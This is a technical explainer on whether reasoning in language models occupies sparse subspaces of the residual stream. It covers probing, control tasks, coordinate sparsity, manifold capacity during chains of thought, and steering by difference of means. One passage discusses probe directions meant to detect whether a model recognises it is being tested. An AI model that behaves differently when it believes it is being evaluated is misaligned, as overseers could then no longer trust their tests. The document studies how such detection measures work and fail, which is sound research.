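# Sparse reasoning subspaces in transformer residual streams and how they are identified

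## What is claimed when reasoning is said to occupy a sparse subspace

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it holds a long vector of numbers, which its layers revise in turn until the model can score candidates for the next token. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers, called activations, represent. Some have reported that a very small part of the vector carries all or part of the model's reasoning. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, isolate 10 dimensions from a total of 1,600 to 4,096, depending on the model. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, isolate two dimensions in one model and one in another.

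Sparse reasoning subspaces are of interest partly for practical reasons. Yuan and Su argue that if models reason in a subspace that is the same across formats, a safety intervention found on English prose should also work on code. But papers on these subspaces make different claims. "Sparse" has at least three meanings in the literature and "reasoning" at least four, and a subspace that passes one experimental test can fail another.

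### The residual stream

The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Its length, d, is fixed for a given model: 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and 8,192 in the 70-billion version, according to Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Every layer then adds two terms to it:

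h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ. a_ℓ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens. m_ℓ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus the sum of all outputs so far. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every item in the vocabulary.

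*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the product of another matrix. A single attention head usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering. Whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Anything that an early layer computes and a much later layer uses has to pass through the stream's d numbers at some token position, which is why people look for reasoning there.

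### Directions, subspaces and projections

A direction is a vector u of length one. The dot product uᵀh measures how far the activation h extends along u. Several directions span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. Its rank k is the largest number of independent directions it contains, meaning that none can be built from the others.

If the columns of a matrix U are k mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of h onto the subspace is UUᵀh. The first multiplication, Uᵀh, gives k coordinates, and the second turns them back into a vector with d entries. The remainder, (I − UUᵀ)h, is perpendicular to the subspace.

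If d = 4, h = (3, 1, −1, 1) and the subspace is the single direction u = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, then uᵀh = 2, the projection is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the remainder is (2, 0, −2, 0). *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) uses the ratio ‖Uᵀh‖²/‖h‖² to measure the share of an activation that lies in a subspace, which is 4/12, or one third, in this example. For a vector pointing in a random direction, the expected ratio is k/d, so ten directions out of 4,096 would capture about 0.24%. But real activations extend much further along some directions than others, so a large share is weak evidence that a subspace has anything to do with reasoning.

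Rotating the columns of U within the subspace does not change UUᵀ, so a claim about a rank-10 subspace does not imply that there are ten separate, nameable meanings.

The transformer architecture gives a reason to expect information to lie along straight lines and in flat subspaces, because layers read from the residual stream through matrices and write to it by addition, and both operations are linear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that models repeatedly rescale the stream's length, which may favour storing information in its direction. Examples go back to older word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version,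 that all features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are.

The strong version has known counterexamples. Several models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, which no single direction can capture. These counterexamples do little to weaken subspace claims, because a circle still lies in a plane. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point by treating a multidimensional feature as a subspace of rank k and a one-dimensional feature as the special case k = 1. The weak version is harder to apply than it sounds because, as Lee and colleagues argue, evidence for one feature does not justify the claim for another, and evidence from one model does not carry over to a model with different training data or architecture. Anyone who says that reasoning occupies a linear subspace therefore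 has to show it for the model, layer and dataset in question.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

In the first sense, a vector is sparse if most of its d coordinates are zero, or if a method needs only a few of its coordinates. In the second, "sparse" means low rank, so the relevant part of the activation has few independent directions, regardless of how many coordinates those directions involve.

The third meaning comes from dictionaries. One writes the activation as

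h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₘWₘ

where b is a constant vector, each Wᵢ is a direction in the dictionary and each xᵢ says how strongly that entry is active on the current token. The dictionary can hold many more entries than the stream has dimensions, but only a few of the xᵢ differ from zero on any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a dictionary from activations. The motive is the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises as the idea that networks pack in more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

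An example in four dimensions is enough to show that these meanings differ. The direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 has rank 1 but uses every coordinate. For the third meaning, we use a dictionary of eight entries: the four coordinate axes, plus (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.

| Set of activations | Coordinates in use | Rank | Dictionary entries active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
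| Multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Vectors of the form (p, q, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | at most 2 |
| One entry at a time, any of the eight | 4 | 4 | 1 |

In the last row, each activation uses as few dictionary entries as possible, yet together the activations span the whole space. So "a few SAE features carry reasoning" and "reasoning lies in a low-rank subspace" are different claims. They coincide only if the same few entries are active on all the relevant tokens.

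When entries overlap, the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model writes it. Suppose a model writes one feature along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1)/√2. Measuring the first feature along (1, 0) also picks up part of the second. Measuring along (1, −1) avoids this interference because that vector is perpendicular to the second feature. Yao and colleagues warn against treating reading and writing directions as interchangeable merely because a computer stores both as lists of d numbers.

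Most claims about reasoning subspaces use the second meaning, sometimes in language that suggests the first. The ten dimensions that Yuan and Su describe replacing are principal components, the main directions along which a set of averages differ. There is no reason to expect each component to be concentrated in a few coordinates.

### Why the choice of coordinates matters

In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Suppose we apply a rotation Q to the d-dimensional stream, so that each vector h becomes Qh. If we also replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WQᵀ, and every matrix W that writes to it with QW, the model gives the same outputs. A reading layer, for example, now computes WQᵀQh, which equals Wh.

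Rotation preserves rank, since a rotated plane is still a plane, but it can change the number of coordinates in use. Rotating the four-dimensional example so that the first new axis points along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 turns the direction that used all four coordinates into (1, 0, 0, 0). Among rotations and reflections, only those that reorder the axes or flip their signs preserve the count for every vector. In their audit of common measures, Yao and colleagues find that any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves exact rank, whereas only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles. The same restriction applies to "effective rank", a popular substitute computed from how variance spreads over directions.

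Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, look for single MLP neurons and small groups of them that predict a feature. They choose neurons because each one passes separately through a nonlinear function, which breaks the rotational symmetry and makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own. They see no corresponding reason to expect sparsity over the coordinates of the residual stream, apart from quirks of optimisation.

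The quirks are large. A feature pointing in a random direction would have about 1/√d of its size on each coordinate, or one sixty-fourth at d = 4,096. Trained models instead have a few coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates. They first removed a small coordinate dependence from the finished model's normalisation step, then rotated the model as described above. This barely changed its loss, which confirmed the theory. They then trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original but had no outliers in the stream.

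With other causes ruled out, the remaining suspect was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update for each parameter separately. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training one small model twice. Excess kurtosis, a measure of outliers that is zero for a bell curve, rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with plain gradient descent plus momentum. They call the result conclusive, though the model had only 12 million parameters and learned from simple children's stories.

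Coordinate sparsity in a trained model can be real, and it can also result from the optimiser. A finding that 50 coordinates suffice for a task describes the model only in the axes that training produced. A simple test is to apply a random rotation to the residual stream that leaves the model's function unchanged, then repeat the search. If the search now needs a thousand coordinates, the sparsity depended on the original axes.

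### Four things that studies call "reasoning"

How a feature is defined can determine whether it looks linear. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations could identify whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy reached 99 per cent when the classifiers instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Reasoning" can be defined in many more ways than the colour of a piece can.

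Sometimes "reasoning" refers to a mode of writing in which the model works step by step instead of answering directly. A direction that separates the two modes may reflect length, layout or typical phrases such as "therefore". *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a similar problem with a related contrast, between mathematics problems and factual questions. In a small Qwen model, a single direction told 200 of each apart with 99.75 per cent accuracy, though the two sets were roughly matched for length. A classifier given only the vocabulary of the questions reached 96 per cent, so the topic of the question could account for most of the separation.

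In other studies, "reasoning" refers to a task variable, a property of the problem that the model must compute to answer. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiments, the variable is whether a short argument is valid.

Yuan and Su instead look for directions that identify a reasoning concept regardless of the form it is written in. On these directions, modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) in prose should lie close to modus ponens in code and far from, say, modular arithmetic. They write each of 18 concepts in English, Chinese and French prose, in Python, in mathematical notation and as structured steps, with three examples per form. A classifier trained on one form and tested on another identified the right concept in 33 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. In all five models, however, surface form influenced the overall arrangement of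 activations more than the concept did.

Finally, "reasoning" can mean how far a partial solution has progressed towards a correct answer, or whether it is still on track. This changes from sentence to sentence within a solution, while the mode of writing stays the same.

A subspace that captures one of these may not capture another, and sometimes cannot. Modus ponens and modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P) are both valid, so a single direction that encodes only validity gives them the same value and cannot distinguish them, as a subspace for concept identity must. Conversely, none of Yuan and Su's 18 concepts is a fallacy, so their method never compares a valid argument with an invalid one, and the resulting subspace would encode validity only by chance. Mode and progress can also differ. A model can write out its steps and make a mistake at the second one, and a direction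 that encodes only whether text is step-by-step would not reflect the mistake.

Two tasks that both look like logic do not necessarily use the same subspace. Kean and Boix-Adsera found that accuracy on a multi-step deduction task fell both when they kept only the subspace for one-step validity and when they removed it. They leave open whether the steps of a longer argument reuse one subspace or use several.

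### Five properties a candidate may have

Suppose a model reads short arguments and must answer 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. At a middle layer, it writes its verdict along a direction v and a copy along a second direction w, and later layers can use either. It also uses a third direction, n, to record whether the argument contains the word "not", but no later layer uses n for this task.

A subspace is *decodable* for a label if a probe, a small classifier fitted to frozen activations, can predict the label from Uᵀh on new examples better than chance. If most of the test arguments that contain "not" happen to be invalid, n is decodable for validity. But if we keep only n and discard the rest of the activation, the model's answers are no better than chance.

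A subspace is *sufficient* if the model still does the task when only that subspace is kept. To test this, the experimenter replaces h with μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), where μ is an average activation, and runs the remaining layers. The direction v passes this test, but removing v alone has no effect because w carries the copy.

A subspace is *necessary* if removing it, by replacing h with μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ), harms task performance clearly more than removing a random subspace of the same rank. In the example, only the plane spanned by v and w is necessary. Decodability does not establish necessity either. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a subspace of 23 directions for parity (whether a count is odd or even). After their removal, a newly trained probe could no longer decode parity from the layer (0.514 accuracy, against 0.5 for guessing), but the model's own performance did not drop.

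*Task selectivity* requires that the intervention affect the target task and spare others. A subspace can be necessary for a task without being selective for it, as Cancedda's work on Llama 2 shows. Early layers write a signal into the 5 per cent of directions that matter least to the unembedding, and attention heads depend on this signal to attend to the first token when they have no useful information to retrieve elsewhere. Without those directions, the 13-billion-parameter model produces repetitive fragments. As long as they were kept, Cancedda could delete a quarter of all directions after layer 12 and the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. This subspace is therefore necessary for any reasoning task, but also for almost everything else the model does.

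A subspace is *causally faithful* to a hypothesis if exchanging its contents between two inputs changes the output in the way the hypothesis predicts. In the last layers of the example model, a subspace might hold the character that the model is about to print, 1 or 2. Removing it would ruin performance on the validity task but not on any control task with letter answers, so it would count as selective. Copying its contents from a run on a valid argument into a run on an invalid one would flip the answer from 2 to 1, as it would if the subspace stored validity. But if the receiving prompt's instructions were reversed so that 1 meant invalid, the model would still print 1, whereas a subspace that stored validity would make it print 2. Kean and Boix-Adsera found such a subspace in the last layer they examined in Qwen3-8B. Removing it ruined performance on factual questions with answers 1 and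 2 but had no effect on the same questions with answers A and B.

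## What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is the easiest test to run for whether activations contain anything related to reasoning, because it needs only stored activations and a label for each. Whether a label counts as decodable depends on the family of probes, the layer and token position, the source of the inputs and the chance baseline. "Validity is decodable" is therefore shorthand for something like "after layer 20, at the last token, a linear probe correctly classifies 85 per cent of arguments from these templates, compared with 50 per cent for guessing".

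### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. She writes 1,000 short arguments, half of them valid, runs the model on each, and stores the residual vector at one layer and one token position. This gives a table with 1,000 rows and d columns. She sets 200 rows aside and fits the probe to the other 800. The standard choice is logistic regression, which turns each activation into a probability:

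p = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting means searching for the weights w and the constant b that give the correct labels the highest probability. A penalty λ‖w‖² usually discourages large weights, which is called regularisation. Without it, the weights grow indefinitely whenever some w separates the two classes perfectly. The experimenter picks λ by checking several values on part of the 800 training rows. She scores the probe on the 200 rows she set aside only after picking λ.

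A two-class linear probe's prediction depends on the activation h only through wᵀh, where w is the probe's weight vector, so its candidate subspace is the single direction w. The probe reads the label along this direction, which may differ from the direction along which the model writes it.

The choice of negative examples largely determines what the direction means. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, the probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for anything political. If the negative examples are random words, the probe may detect people in general.

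### Sparse probing

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that can put weight on at most k of the d coordinates, rather than on all of them. With d = 4,096, there are about 8.4 million ways to choose two coordinates and about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose ten, so exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as k grows.

Most shortcuts score each coordinate separately and keep the top k. The score may be the difference between the coordinate's average values in the two classes, the mutual information between the coordinate and the label, or the size of the coordinate's weight in a probe trained on all coordinates with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Gurnee and colleagues add two methods. One fits a series of probes, each using only the highest-weighted coordinates from the one before, until k remain. The other uses an optimisation algorithm that can prove it has found the best set, but only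 for small k. With every method, they then fit a new logistic regression on the chosen coordinates. They probed for more than 100 features in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, always using MLP neurons, where they had a reason to expect sparsity.

The usual output is a curve of accuracy against k, the number of coordinates the probe uses. If accuracy at k = 1 nearly matches that of the full probe, one coordinate is enough to predict the label. If the curve climbs slowly, the probe needs many. Once the coordinates are fixed, a k-sparse linear probe has only k + 1 adjustable numbers, so it has little capacity to memorise. But the search over coordinates adds flexibility, and among thousands of coordinates some will match the label by chance.

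### When the accuracy comes from the probe

A linear probe can fit any labelling of its training examples when the activations have many more coordinates than there are examples. Fitting 200 examples exactly means solving 200 equations wᵀhᵢ = yᵢ, where each yᵢ is +1 or −1, for 4,096 unknown weights. If the activations are linearly independent, each of the 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings has infinitely many solutions, with 3,896 dimensions left free. Perfect accuracy on such a training set therefore carries no information about the model.

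Testing a probe on new inputs can show whether it has only memorized its training examples. If a coin toss decides the label of each example, no probe can do better than 50 per cent on average on examples it has not seen. But a probe can still learn a task that the model does not perform, by combining other information in the activations.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. Because the assignment is the same in training and test data, a probe can do well by recognising the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's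 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. "Control-task gap" is a clearer name, since "task selectivity" already refers to interventions.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Control-task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech with similar accuracy. But the large MLP can also learn almost any assignment of labels to words, as the control task shows, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a second task, finding each word's grammatical parent, an MLP probe did slightly better on the control (93.0 per cent) than on the real labels (92.3). The gap between real and control accuracy can also change conclusions about where a model represents something. A linear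 part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the gap was wider on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

Critics soon questioned what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language because "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, which made it look like the least selective method, although other tests suggested otherwise. One explanation is that an activation that identifies the word also determines any label that depends only on the word, however arbitrary. *Information-Theoretic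 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorisation makes this code longer, so a probe that memorises scores worse without any tuning of its size.

Control tasks for reasoning have to attach random labels to something that appears in both training and test data, such as the topic or the sentence template, because arguments and mathematics problems do not recur the way words do. If each of 1,000 unique arguments gets its own random label, expected accuracy on new arguments is 50 per cent, and the gap between real and control accuracy only shows how far the real probe is above chance. If a probe learns arbitrary labels for 20 templates as well as it learns validity, it may have learned which templates tend to be valid.

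The same concern applies to directions found without training a probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, re-examined published directions that supposedly reflect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Directions built to contain no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score. Surface form alone separated most of the test prompts from the ordinary ones.

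### Decodable information that the model does not use

Even a wide control-task gap would not show that the model uses what the probe decodes. The information may lie along a direction that no later layer reads for the task, as the record of the word "not" did in the earlier example.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, is an early test of whether a model uses the information a probe finds. The experimenter fits a linear probe, projects its direction out of the activations, fits a new probe to what is left, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. The model then continues from the altered activations. If its predictions barely change, it did not depend on the linearly decodable information. *Refit the Probe* gives a recent example, in which removing the parity subspace left performance intact. If the predictions do change, the experimenter still has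 to compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

### Probe accuracy and manifold capacity during a chain of thought

A model can also use a piece of information at one point in a solution and not at the next. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tracked individual intermediate results through a chain of thought, the written steps that a model produces before its answer. They gave models nested Boolean expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)). The dataset included 256 expressions of the greatest depth, each with 31 operations, or nodes. Their main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, answered 99.2 per cent of these correctly when it wrote out its steps and 59 per cent when it had to answer immediately.

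A fixed output format let Chun and colleagues line up the solutions. For every node, the model wrote a header, then the logic, then the result. They recorded activations at the end of each marker, including the point just before the model wrote "True" or "False". They then grouped the 256 activations by one node's correct value and asked how well the two groups separated.

A probe answers this question with its accuracy on held-out expressions. Manifold capacity answers it by asking how few random dimensions would suffice to separate the groups. The calculation flips the sign of every activation whose node is false, then considers the cone that the resulting vectors generate, meaning all their sums with non-negative weights. If Π(t) is the point of the cone closest to a random Gaussian vector t, then

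N* = average of ‖Π(t)‖², and capacity α = 2/N*

N* is the number of random dimensions needed to separate the two groups. If all the signed activations point the same way, the cone is a single ray, N* is 0.5 and α is 4. If the 256 activations are mutually perpendicular, N* is 128 and α is about 0.016, whatever the labels. A linear probe would fit the training data perfectly in both cases. Capacity distinguishes two tight, well-separated groups from points that are separable only because there are so many dimensions.

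At layer 20, a node's capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the node's result, then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again, but less, when the model used that result to solve the next node up. Probe accuracy peaked when capacity did, but stayed above 90 per cent while the model worked through the next two nodes. The rise in capacity began in layers 13 to 15 and spread to all layers just before the model wrote the result. Afterwards, capacity fell mainly in the middle and later layers and lasted longer in the early ones.

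The second rise did not depend on the model repeating the earlier results in its text. When the prompt made the model replace the logic line with asterisks, the capacity of the earlier results still rose at that point. The pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, and in a task where the model had to extract facts such as age and income from a paragraph and decide whether an applicant was eligible. All the models were small or medium-sized, and all the problems had a fixed tree structure. Chun and colleagues leave larger models and open-ended mathematics to future work.

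They interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has retained a result, and high capacity as a sign that the result is ready for use. On this view, the model compresses each result after use to make room for the next. The same measurements could also arise without active compression. If a node's value stays on the same direction at the same strength while the model starts writing other things to the stream, the two groups spread out along those other directions and capacity falls. A probe stays accurate because the new variation doesn't affect its output. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would need to track both the distance between the group averages and the spread around them, and intervene on the activations to show that the model uses the peaks in capacity.

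The direction that separated true from false for a given node also changed. The direction found while the model was solving the node was mostly perpendicular to the one found when the model later used the result. The later direction was consistent across the tree, with one direction for left-hand inputs and another for right-hand inputs. A probe fitted at one of these stages would therefore tend to fail at the other, even though the variable is the same. This complicates any search for the subspace of an intermediate result, because the answer can depend on which token is examined.

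### The sparse reward subsystem

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) make one of the most direct claims that a few coordinates carry reasoning-related information. They study progress, meaning how likely the model is to reach a correct answer from its current point. They call two sets of residual-stream coordinates value neurons and dopamine neurons, by analogy with the brain's reward system.

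The value of a partial solution is the probability that the model, continuing from there, will end with a correct answer. Xu and colleagues trained a probe, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units, to predict this value from activations at a single layer. The training method, temporal-difference learning, pushes the prediction at each token towards the prediction at the next token, and the last prediction towards 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. They mostly tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They measured AUC, the probability that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher prediction than one it gets wrong. Random predictions would give an AUC of 0.5.

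The value coordinates were identified by summing the absolute weights that connect each input coordinate to the probe's hidden units. The coordinates with the smallest sums were removed, and AUC was measured again with the rest. AUC stayed roughly flat even with 99 per cent of the inputs pruned, which leaves about 36 of 3,584 coordinates in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The curves were similar in several layers, in Llama and Phi models, and on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following benchmarks.

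The dopamine coordinates concern changes in value. Xu and colleagues split each solution into paragraphs, had the model finish the problem several times from each break, and estimated value as the share of correct answers. A paragraph that raises the estimate has a positive temporal-difference error, and one containing a mistake tends to have a negative error. They trained a smaller MLP probe to predict these errors, using only paragraphs that changed the estimate by more than 0.3. Pruning again left the probe's performance largely unchanged, but it was modest. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.281 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. When they used the probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at every step, average accuracy across three models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was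 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for a random choice.

The value predictions are also modest, with an average AUC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, and in the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it beat the value coordinates on both benchmarks. The comparison also favours the value coordinates, because their AUC comes from the best pruning level. At the end of the solution, AUC stayed mostly above 0.8, but by then the activations can reflect everything the model has written.

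Xu and colleagues report neither a control task nor the AUC of a probe that keeps 36 random coordinates. A control task would be useful because their probe, an MLP with about 1,000 hidden units, is the type that did worst in Hewitt and Liang's comparison. Even with 36 inputs, its first layer has about 37,000 weights, whereas a 36-sparse linear probe has 36.

Their strongest evidence comes from interventions rather than probing. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they set the top 1 per cent of value coordinates to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500, which was 75.2 per cent without the intervention.

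| Layer | Value coordinates set to zero (%) | Random coordinates set to zero (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |

Zeroing coordinates from a probe trained to predict the next token made no difference to accuracy. Zeroing those chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activations, reduced average accuracy across the four layers to 65.8 per cent, while zeroing value coordinates reduced it to 20.3 per cent.

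These results are good evidence that the model needs the selected coordinates for mathematics, but weaker evidence that it needs them for an estimate of its own success. A model without such an estimate should still be able to solve many problems, so a fall in accuracy to 1.2 per cent suggests that the coordinates carry much other information. The selected set may also include some of the stream's outlier coordinates, and zeroing those removes much more of the activation than zeroing random ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possible confound. In layer 2 they compared their set with several known groups of unusual coordinates, and none did as much damage. The most damaging, so-called rogue dimensions, lowered accuracy to 65.8 per cent. A random set with the same total magnitude as the selected coordinates would be a closer match.

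Zeroing the layer-2 value coordinates on other benchmarks tested whether the effect is specific to reasoning. Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82.2 to 66.2 on ARC, a set of science questions. It changed little on two tests of factual recall, from 42.6 to 46.2 and from 27.2 to 24.2. But the tasks also differ in length. A mathematics solution can run to hundreds of tokens, any of which a damaged model can get wrong, while a factual answer takes only a few. Asking the damaged model to copy or summarise a long text would help separate the effect of length from that of reasoning.

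The sets carry over between datasets and related models to some extent. Xu and colleagues measured overlap as the number of shared coordinates divided by the number in at least one set. After 99 per cent pruning, the base Qwen model and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning had overlaps of 0.236 to 0.290, compared with 0.005 for random sets. Two sets of 36 coordinates would therefore share about 14 to 16, compared with less than one by chance. These models are not independent, however, because two started from the weights of the third. Sets from different datasets also overlapped more than chance in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a value probe trained on MATH500 achieved an AUC of 0.692 on GSM8K, compared with 0.661 for question length. Xu and colleagues also mention a pre-registered replication by Nell Watson but do not give its results.

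### Whether the model stores it in those coordinates

If a probe's pruning curve stays flat down to 1 per cent of the coordinates, those coordinates are enough to decode the model's estimate of success. Many other small sets might do equally well, so the curve does not show that the model keeps the estimate only in those coordinates. For example, suppose an activation varies only along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. Each of the four coordinates equals half the stored value, so a 1-sparse probe can decode it perfectly from any one of them. But the model stores the value along a direction that uses all four, and if the probe's coordinate is deleted, the value can still be decoded from any of the other three.

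The problem remains when activations are noisy, as real ones are. Suppose each of the 4,096 coordinates carries the label weakly, with class averages half a standard deviation apart and independent noise. Summing k coordinates increases the separation to √k/2 standard deviations, and the best possible accuracy is as follows.

| Coordinates used | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 4 | 69 |
| 16 | 84 |
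| 36 | 93 |
| 100 | 99 |

The information here is spread as evenly as possible, yet fewer than 1 per cent of the coordinates give 93 per cent accuracy. Any 36 coordinates are enough, and the stream contains 113 non-overlapping sets of 36. A method that ranks coordinates will still return one set, which depends on chance variation in the training data. The curve can level off with even fewer coordinates when the label is hard to predict. For example, whether a model will solve a problem depends partly on chance, so a few coordinates may be enough to reach the highest AUC that any probe could achieve.

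Several checks can distinguish a special set of coordinates from an interchangeable one. The experimenter can fit new probes to random sets of the same size. She can also remove the chosen coordinates and search again among the rest, counting how many rounds it takes for accuracy to fall. Finally, she can repeat the whole selection on fresh data and compare the results.

Xu and colleagues' findings provide part of this evidence. The sets from related models overlap far more than they would if the selection chose arbitrarily among equivalent coordinates. Yet more than half of each set is different, as expected if a core of preferred coordinates had many substitutes. Some of the differences may come from the models themselves. Repeating the selection on one model with newly sampled solutions would rule out that source, and Xu and colleagues list whether the sets are stable under such resampling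 as an open question.

The experiments show that zeroing the value coordinates hurts the model's performance more than zeroing random ones, but not that the value coordinates are better at predicting success. If 36 other coordinates predicted success equally well, and zeroing them left the model's mathematical performance intact, the damage from zeroing the original set would have to come from something other than the loss of the value estimate.

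## Subspaces built from contrasts and averages

Researchers compute many published subspaces with a fixed formula instead of training a probe. They apply the formula to averages, to pairs of activations or to the model's own weights. These formulas have fewer settings to tune, but each returns a subspace for any input, so what the result can mean depends on the data. For example, a formula for the "reasoning direction" would still return a direction if researchers applied it to recipes and weather reports.

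### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest formula takes two groups of inputs, such as reasoning problems R and recall questions M, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

r = μ_R − μ_M

Averaging within each group cancels whatever varies among its members, such as the particular numbers in a mathematics problem, and subtracting the two averages cancels whatever the groups have in common. Everything that differs on average between the groups stays in r, including any differences in topic, length and vocabulary.

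Suppose a need for reasoning moves the activation by (1, 0) and mathematical vocabulary moves it by (0, 3). If all the reasoning problems are mathematical and none of the recall questions are, r = (1, 3), and vocabulary accounts for 90 per cent of its squared length. If half of each group is mathematical, r = (1, 0). In both cases r has rank 1, because the formula always returns a single vector.

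Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this formula to four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using activations at the last token of each question. Their reasoning group contained GSM8K and its multilingual version, MGSM. Their memory group contained PopQA, a set of factual questions, and humanities questions from C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. They had GPT-4o rate each question in MMLU-Pro, another exam benchmark, from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning), and divided the questions between the two groups at 0.5.

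The direction separated the two groups in all four models. Among MMLU-Pro questions, the projection onto this direction also rose with GPT-4o's rating, with a rank correlation of 0.840 in Llama 3 8B and 0.752 in Mistral 7B. Some correlation is expected because these questions were grouped using the same ratings.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Hong and colleagues added αr to h at one layer, with positive α for reasoning datasets and negative α for memory datasets. They tuned the size of α on validation questions. Accuracy changed by the following amounts, in percentage points.

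| Model | MMLU-Pro (memory) | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +7.2 | +2.2 | +2.2 | +9.3 | +4.1 | +6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +12.6 | +1.1 | 0 | +15.5 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
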